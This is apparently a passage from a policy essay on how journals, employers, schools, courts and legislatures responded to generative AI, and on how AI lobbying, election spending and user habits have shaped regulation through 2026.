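By January 2023 several papers had listed ChatGPT as a co-author. *Nature* and *Science* both responded before the end of the month. *Nature* said a chatbot can't be an author, because an author has to take responsibility for the work. It let researchers use one if they disclosed it. *Science* also banned text written by AI and said breaking the rule would count as scientific misconduct. It dropped the ban that November and asked for disclosure instead.

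Leading journals issued guidance on generative AI faster than large publishers did. Ganjavi and colleagues (*BMJ*, 2024) checked the websites of 100 highly ranked journals and the 100 largest academic publishers during 2023, and found guidance at 87% of the journals but only 24% of the publishers. Nearly all of those with guidance barred AI from being listed as an author. He and Bu found in *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge in AI-assisted academic writing* (2025) that 70% of 5,114 journals had an AI policy, usually one that required disclosure.

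Authors have mostly ignored the disclosure rules. He and Bu examined about 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found that 76 of them, or 0.1%, disclosed using AI. Yet Kobak and colleagues estimated that at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts published in 2024 had passed through a language model, based on a sudden rise in words that chatbots favour, such as "delves". Some non-disclosure is within the rules, since certain publishers don't ask authors to declare AI help with grammar and style, but that exemption is unlikely to explain a gap of more than a hundredfold.

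He and Bu also found that AI-assisted writing grew about as much in journals with a policy as in those without. This is weaker evidence that the policies failed than their title suggests, because rules that ask for disclosure aren't meant to reduce use.

### Employers

Samsung let engineers in its chip business use ChatGPT in March 2023. Within about three weeks, staff had pasted in confidential source code and the contents of a meeting. The company banned generative AI on its devices at the start of May, mainly because it couldn't retrieve or delete data on another company's servers. JPMorgan Chase had restricted ChatGPT in February without reporting any leak. In 2024 the bank began giving tens of thousands of employees its own assistant, which ran on OpenAI's models. By then the bank could control where its data went, which removed the main objection to the technology.

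The best recent figures on company policies come from a McKinsey and Stanford HAI survey of business leaders that excluded China. The share of organisations with no responsible-AI policy fell from 24% in 2024 to 11% in 2025. The other 89% may not all have rules on what staff can type into a chatbot, because a responsible-AI policy can cover only the products a company sells. Organisations scored an average of 2.3 on a four-point scale of how fully they had put responsible AI into practice.

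Employees often used AI at work without waiting for permission. In a 2024 survey by Microsoft and LinkedIn, 78% of people who used AI at work said they brought their own tools. In a 2025 study of 47 countries by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, more than half of employees said they had hidden their use of AI and passed off its output as their own work. Microsoft and KPMG both sell products or advice that would solve this problem, but their results fit what happened at Samsung. Banning AI on company devices can also push staff to use it on their own phones, where the employer sees even less.

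Business leaders aren't sure that their policies help. In the McKinsey survey, 25% said that responsible-AI policies had reduced the number of AI incidents, up from 17% a year earlier. But among organisations that had incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%, and the share rating their own response as excellent fell from 28% to 18%. Companies were using more AI in 2025, so the rise in incidents doesn't prove that the policies failed. Gaps in knowledge and training were the most common obstacle, cited by 59%, which seems to conflict with the idea that people learn what they need to know about AI by using it.

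### Speed compared with legislatures

The early rules make organisations look much faster than they are, because they come from the quickest of a very large number. The United States has about 13,000 school districts and 50 state legislatures. Suppose that each of them had the same one-in-a-thousand chance of acting on ChatGPT within two months. About 13 districts would then have acted in time, while the chance that even one state did would be

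1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 5%

Districts would appear far more responsive than legislatures even though each one was exactly as slow.

The typical district is a fairer comparison. By CoSN's count, somewhat more than half of districts had guidelines of some kind by early 2025, a little over two years after ChatGPT's launch. That is only a little faster than the EU's 32 months, and a school policy is much simpler than the AI Act. More than three years after the launch, the typical district still had no new policy specifically on AI.

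Organisations can respond faster than legislatures partly because fewer people have to agree. A chancellor can have a website blocked in an afternoon, and a judge can issue an order for one courtroom without asking anybody, but a bill has to get through committees and two chambers and then be signed. Political scientists call these steps veto points because the bill can be stopped at any of them.

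The people who encounter the problem are also close to those who can act on it. Banks wrote that New York restricted ChatGPT partly because of concerns raised by the city's educators. A teacher who receives a suspicious essay can tell the head, who can tell the district. To get a state law passed over the same complaint, someone would have to interest a legislator in it, and it would compete with the state's other problems.

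Some decisions are also easier to reverse than others. New York could lift its block by changing a setting, so it made sense to act before thinking it through. The EU needed more than eight months just to postpone part of the AI Act, and a legislature has good reason to wait if it expects to be stuck with its first attempt.

The speed of a response depends more on the kind of rule than on the kind of institution. When New York's schools wrote guidance through a formal process of drafting, public comment and council hearings, they took nearly three years to publish the draft and another five months to replace it. Judge Starr responded to *Mata* within days, while the appeals court above him considered a similar rule for seven months and then abandoned it. Regulators can also act quickly when they use existing powers, as Italy's did with ChatGPT.

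### Which rules lasted and which ones worked

Most of the quick bans were short-lived. New York's lasted four and a half months and the one at *Science* about ten. David Banks, New York's schools chancellor, still thought the initial caution had been justified, and a short pause does little harm if an organisation uses it to work out something better. New York, however, didn't have a replacement policy until almost three years after it lifted its ban.

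Rules that applied an existing duty to the new tool lasted better. Lawyers' duty to check their citations and *Nature*'s position that authors must answer for their work have both remained in place through several generations of chatbots, and neither depends on what a particular model can do. Florida's 2026 rule is close in substance to Starr's 2023 certificate, so the early orders may also have supplied wording for the formal rules that followed. Kingdon thought a policy window requires this kind of ready-made solution.

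Even a durable rule may not change what people do. The rules in this section ask individuals to disclose their AI use, check the output or refrain from using AI, usually in private, where breaking the rule saves time and nobody is likely to notice. Invented citations are the easiest violation to catch because anyone can look up a case, yet courts were still finding about five a day in 2026.

The most effective response came from Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, and it didn't depend on lawyers being more careful. Castel had attached one of the invented decisions to his ruling as a warning, and both databases at first copied it in as ordinary text, with links to the other fake cases it cited. UNC Law Library reports that within days both companies had replaced the text with an image and added a disclaimer. Other courts have since cited *Mata* more than 260 times, but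 only one has cited the fake case, in a decision disciplining a lawyer.

The dates are strong evidence that public use made these organisations act. New York would not have blocked ChatGPT in January 2023 if OpenAI had kept it in the laboratory, and no judge would have asked about it. But public use prompted action by giving these organisations a problem they wouldn't otherwise have had. The argument for early release also requires evidence that dealing with the first tools left them better prepared for the next.

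The evidence that public use of AI tools speeds up institutional response is mixed. Far more districts train their teachers on AI than a year ago, and JPMorgan found a safer way to use the technology it had restricted. But New York's officials, who had admitted that ChatGPT caught them off guard, were unprepared again when AI features appeared in software their schools had already bought.

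## Whether wide use also builds resistance to regulation

When New York City decided to disable AI features in 38 programs, its schools were already using those programs. Restricting a tool is usually harder once people depend on it. Collingridge saw this as a problem of expense and difficulty, but it is also political, because the people a restriction would hurt can organise to prevent it. Wide use could therefore delay a response as well as prompt one.

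### Policy feedback and concentrated interests

Political scientists use the term policy feedback for the way a policy changes later politics, often by giving people a reason to want to keep it. The usual example is Social Security, the American state pension, which gave retired people a strong reason to vote and to punish politicians who threatened their payments. Leaving a new product unregulated is also a policy, and it can gain defenders in the same way. With AI, these could include customers who like the tools, businesses that have built them into their products, developers and investors who earn money from them, and governments that hope for economic or military advantage.

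These groups don't have equal influence. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that a small group with a lot at stake organises more easily than a large group whose members each have little at stake. As an invented example, suppose a rule would cost ten companies $50 million each and save 100 million people $10 each. The public would gain $1 billion, twice what the companies would lose. Each company would still be willing to pay lobbyists $1 million to avoid its loss, but few people would write to a senator to save $10.

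By this reasoning, ordinary chatbot users shouldn't be much of an obstacle to regulation, since most rules would burden each of them very little. *Are We All Amazon Primed?* (Culpepper and Thelen, 2020) argues that users of very large technology companies can still deter regulation. Politicians expect a backlash if they interfere with something people rely on every day, so they hold back even if nobody lobbies them. Culpepper and Thelen call this platform power. It weakens when people judge a company as citizens, for instance by its effect on elections or privacy, rather than as consumers who want a cheap ride.

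### How Uber used its riders

Ride-hailing is a test case. Uber and Lyft usually started operating in American cities without asking permission, and 64 cities responded with 130 bans between 2009 and 2019. The companies then asked state legislatures for laws that would legalise their services and override the cities. Uber also used its app to ask riders to sign petitions.

The best-known campaign was against New York City's government in 2015, when Mayor Bill de Blasio wanted to limit the number of Uber cars. The sociologist Edward Walker describes how Uber offered free rides to a rally at City Hall and added a "de Blasio's Uber" feature to its app, which showed no available cars and linked to a petition. The city postponed its decision and limited the number of cars in 2018, so the riders' support delayed the limit by three years. Seidl (2020), in *The Politics of Platform Capitalism*, concludes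 from the New York case that whether regulation succeeds depends on which side can assemble a broad coalition.

Wen, Walker and Yue (2025), in *By the People and for the People*, studied such campaigns in all 50 states from 2012 to 2019. They recorded when each state legalised ride-hailing and how many of four safety rules it adopted. The companies opposed all four rules, which were extra insurance, fingerprinting of drivers, commercial licences and yearly vehicle inspections.

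| Company's strategy | Rate at which states legalised ride-hailing | Strictness of safety rules |
|---|---|---|
| Asking users to petition the state | More than four times as high | Over 75% higher |
| More lobbyists (an increase of one standard deviation) | Almost 50% higher | 20% lower |

Riders helped Uber become legal, but states where it had asked for their help also regulated it more strictly. No state had more than three of the four rules, so the 75% difference probably amounts to only about one extra rule.

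Uber presumably asked riders for help where it expected strong opposition, and that opposition could also explain the stricter rules. Wen and colleagues tried to correct for this by using Airbnb hosts' protests to predict where Uber would run campaigns. The correction works only if those protests had no other connection with ride-hailing law. The researchers couldn't be sure of that, so they make no causal claim. They found the link between campaigns and stricter rules only where riders could edit the message to their legislator, and some riders may have asked for safer rides. Uber's campaigns peaked in 2015 and then became much rarer, while the company kept hiring lobbyists.

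Columbia Business School's *When Customers Become Lobbyists* mentions TikTok as another company that mobilised its users. In March 2024 TikTok urged them to call Congress about a bill that could ban the app. Calls flooded congressional offices, and the committee considering the bill approved it by 50 votes to 0 the same day.

Users seem to help a company most when it is fighting for permission to operate. Chatbots were legal in most countries from the start, so AI companies have rarely needed that kind of help. Their disputes with governments are mainly about audits, liability and reporting, and on issues like these Uber got more help from lobbyists than from its riders.

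### Lobbyists and witnesses

Businesses reacted to ChatGPT much faster than legislatures did. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026) counts federal lobbyists who reported working on AI, self-driving vehicles or data centres. The number stayed at about 1,300 from 2020 to 2022, jumped to 2,210 in 2023 and reached 3,570 in 2025, which was 26% of all federal lobbyists. The number of clients they represented rose from just over 300 in 2022 to more than 1,000. Unlike the number of state AI laws, the number of lobbyists shows a clear break just after ChatGPT's launch.

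Most of this lobbying came from outside the technology sector. Walmart had 28 lobbyists working on AI in 2025, and so did the American Hospital Association. The theory of policy feedback predicts this pattern if ordinary businesses have come to depend on AI, but the count doesn't show what the lobbyists asked for. Netflix and News Corp are also on the list, and companies like these may want protection from AI developers. A lobbyist who mentioned AI once during the year counts the same as one who worked on nothing else.

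Spending on lobbying has also grown. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. Meta alone spent $5.9 million, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), though it also lobbies on many other issues. Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026) puts all AI lobbying in 2025 at a record $130 million. American companies don't have to report how much they spend on each issue, so these totals include some lobbying on other subjects.

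Industry has become more prominent at congressional hearings on AI as well. Stanford HAI gives these shares of witnesses:

| Congress | Industry | Government | Academia | Other, including civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 115th (2017–2018) | 13% | 35% | 26% | 26% |
| 116th (2019–2020) | 19% | 17% | 35% | 30% |
| 117th (2021–2022) | 28% | 25% | 19% | 28% |
| 118th (2023–2024) | 27% | 15% | 25% | 33% |
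| 119th (2025 only) | 37% | 10% | 15% | 38% |

More than half of the rise in industry's share of witnesses, from 13% to 37%, came before ChatGPT launched, so the chatbot boom can't explain most of it. Industry's share then stayed flat in the first Congress after the launch, when the number of witnesses grew most. The 13% also probably represents only a handful of people, because few witnesses testified about AI in those years, while the 37% in 2025 represents about 38 people.

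Company witnesses sometimes support regulation. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate hearing that the government should license the most powerful models. But a larger share of industry witnesses still gives companies more influence over which problems and solutions members of Congress hear about. Academics and officials, who might correct company witnesses, fell from 61% of witnesses in 2017 and 2018 to 25% in 2025.

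### Election spending on both sides

AI developers, their leaders and their investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Much of it went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. That is less than half a percent of the roughly $41 billion the American AI market earned in 2025, so the industry can easily afford to give that much again.

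The money went to two opposing networks (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats.

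The biggest fight between Leading the Future and Public First was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost the June primary, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The two networks spent about two fifths of their primary money on this contest, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

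After that the networks mostly avoided close races. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. One exception was the Senate race in South Carolina, where groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican candidate, Darline Graham. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". White (2026) finds in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that most of the money AI and cryptocurrency super PACs put into competitive races backed losers. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

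These defeats are weak evidence that voters punished candidates for taking AI money. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats won control of Congress. Many Republicans would therefore have lost no matter who paid for their campaigns. The spending may also deter legislators from proposing regulation. A state legislator considering a bill like the RAISE Act now knows that one of that act's authors faced $8 million of hostile spending. If the legislator quietly drops the idea, the bill will not appear in any count.

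### Federal attempts to stop state laws

Companies that dislike state laws can ask Congress to override them, as Uber asked states to override cities. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to include a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in a major spending bill. The moratorium would have helped AI companies, a concentrated interest, but when senators had to vote on it in public on 1 July, they removed it by 99 votes to 1.

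President Trump's executive order that December, which didn't need a vote, set up a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose federal money for broadband. The order left child safety, data centres and state purchases of AI to the states. Its stated aim was to "enhance the United States’ global AI dominance", an ambition that doesn't depend much on how many Americans use chatbots.

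If the order deterred states, those with the most broadband funding at stake should have passed fewer AI laws. Brennen compared the 29 states that had enacted AI laws by 1 July 2026, ten fewer than a year earlier, with the rest. The 29 states had an average of $742 million in broadband funding, and the others had $921 million. Adding California, which has since passed AI laws, to the first group narrows the gap to about $780 million against $874 million. (Brennen gives these last two figures the other way round, but that doesn't fit the earlier averages.) Texas alone could explain the remaining gap, since it has the largest allocation of any state and its legislature didn't meet in 2026.

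There was no clear partisan pattern either. AI laws passed in 61% of the states where Republicans controlled both chambers and the governorship, and in 69% of those where Democrats did. The order may still have discouraged some states, but the figures don't show which ones.

The order's effect on the content of state laws is more plausible. States concentrated on child safety, data centres and consumer protection, and the order had exempted the first two. For the previous 15 years, state laws on data centres had mostly given them tax breaks. In 2026, both Republican and Democratic states restricted them, for example by making them pay for the electricity infrastructure they need. States also enacted at least six laws restricting health insurers' use of AI. By contrast, only Illinois's legislature had passed a broad frontier safety bill by July. Polls showed opposition to data centres, so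 they, like companion chatbots, would probably have attracted attention even without the order.

### Colorado's retreat

Colorado is the clearest case of a state that regulated AI early and then backed down. Its 2024 law aimed to prevent discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring, housing and medical care. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect. They tried to narrow it in 2025 but couldn't agree, so they postponed it and cut it back the following year.

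The postponement came four months before Trump's order, so federal pressure can't explain it, though it may have contributed to the later cuts. Olson's argument fits better. The law would have imposed paperwork and legal risk on every employer, landlord or hospital that used such a system for important decisions, and these organisations knew it would affect them, unlike most of the people it protected. Texas legislators did something similar in a single session in 2025, removing most of the duties on private companies from a broad AI bill before passing it.

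Both cases support the idea that dependent businesses resist regulation. But the software involved was often unrelated to chatbots. Employers were using programs to sort job applications well before 2022, so this resistance might have appeared even if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT.

### Whether users resisted

Ordinary users seem to have done little to oppose AI regulation. Most heavy users in Annenberg's survey said the government had done too little. These users were somewhat more satisfied with existing policy than non-users, and in the British experiment, half an hour with ChatGPT made people somewhat less supportive of limits. Such effects could make voters slightly less demanding, but that is much weaker resistance than campaigning against a bill.

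No AI company appears to have put a petition against a law in its chatbot, as Uber did in its app with "de Blasio's Uber". The complaints about the June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models came largely from companies that needed the models for security work. In New York's schools, where parents and teachers had seen AI in use for years, the pressure was for stricter rules.

Users can organise when they lose something they like. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced an older model, GPT-4o, with GPT-5, and so many people complained that the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. A law that took away a popular chatbot might provoke the same reaction. But most of the rules that legislatures have considered for frontier models, such as audits and incident reports, wouldn't change anything users notice, so the lack of resistance so far is only weak evidence against platform power.

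Not all AI companies resist regulation either. OpenAI now asks for mandatory federal rules, and Anthropic has given millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to Public First, on condition that it doesn't spend the money on elections. This is evidence against the simplest version of the mechanism, in which revenue makes every developer oppose regulation. But a company can support regulation and still want to choose the rules. OpenAI's proposal would eventually override state laws on the same risks, which Leading the Future also wants. Large developers may also be able to afford audits more easily than their smaller competitors.

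### Whether people get used to AI

Wide use could also weaken demand for regulation without anyone resisting it, if people stop worrying. Psychologists use the term habituation for a response that weakens as its trigger is repeated. A person who was alarmed by a fluent chatbot in 2022 may barely notice a much more capable one in 2026.

National polls don't show concern about AI fading. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, and was 50% in June 2025 and 52% in June 2026. The share of adults who use ChatGPT more than doubled after the summer of 2023, so concern rose when few people had tried the tool and then stayed level as use spread.

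Users could still become less concerned as they get used to AI, even if the national level of concern doesn't change. Suppose a third of adults use chatbots, and 50% of users and 53% of non-users are concerned. Later, half of adults use them, and concern has fallen to 45% among users but risen to 59% among non-users. The national figure is 52% both times. To detect such a change, researchers would have to publish results for the same people over several years, separating those who took up AI from those who didn't.

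Even that comparison would be hard to interpret, because AI keeps changing. People may get used to chatbots and then start worrying about their jobs or a nearby data centre. In November 2026, four years after ChatGPT's release, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.
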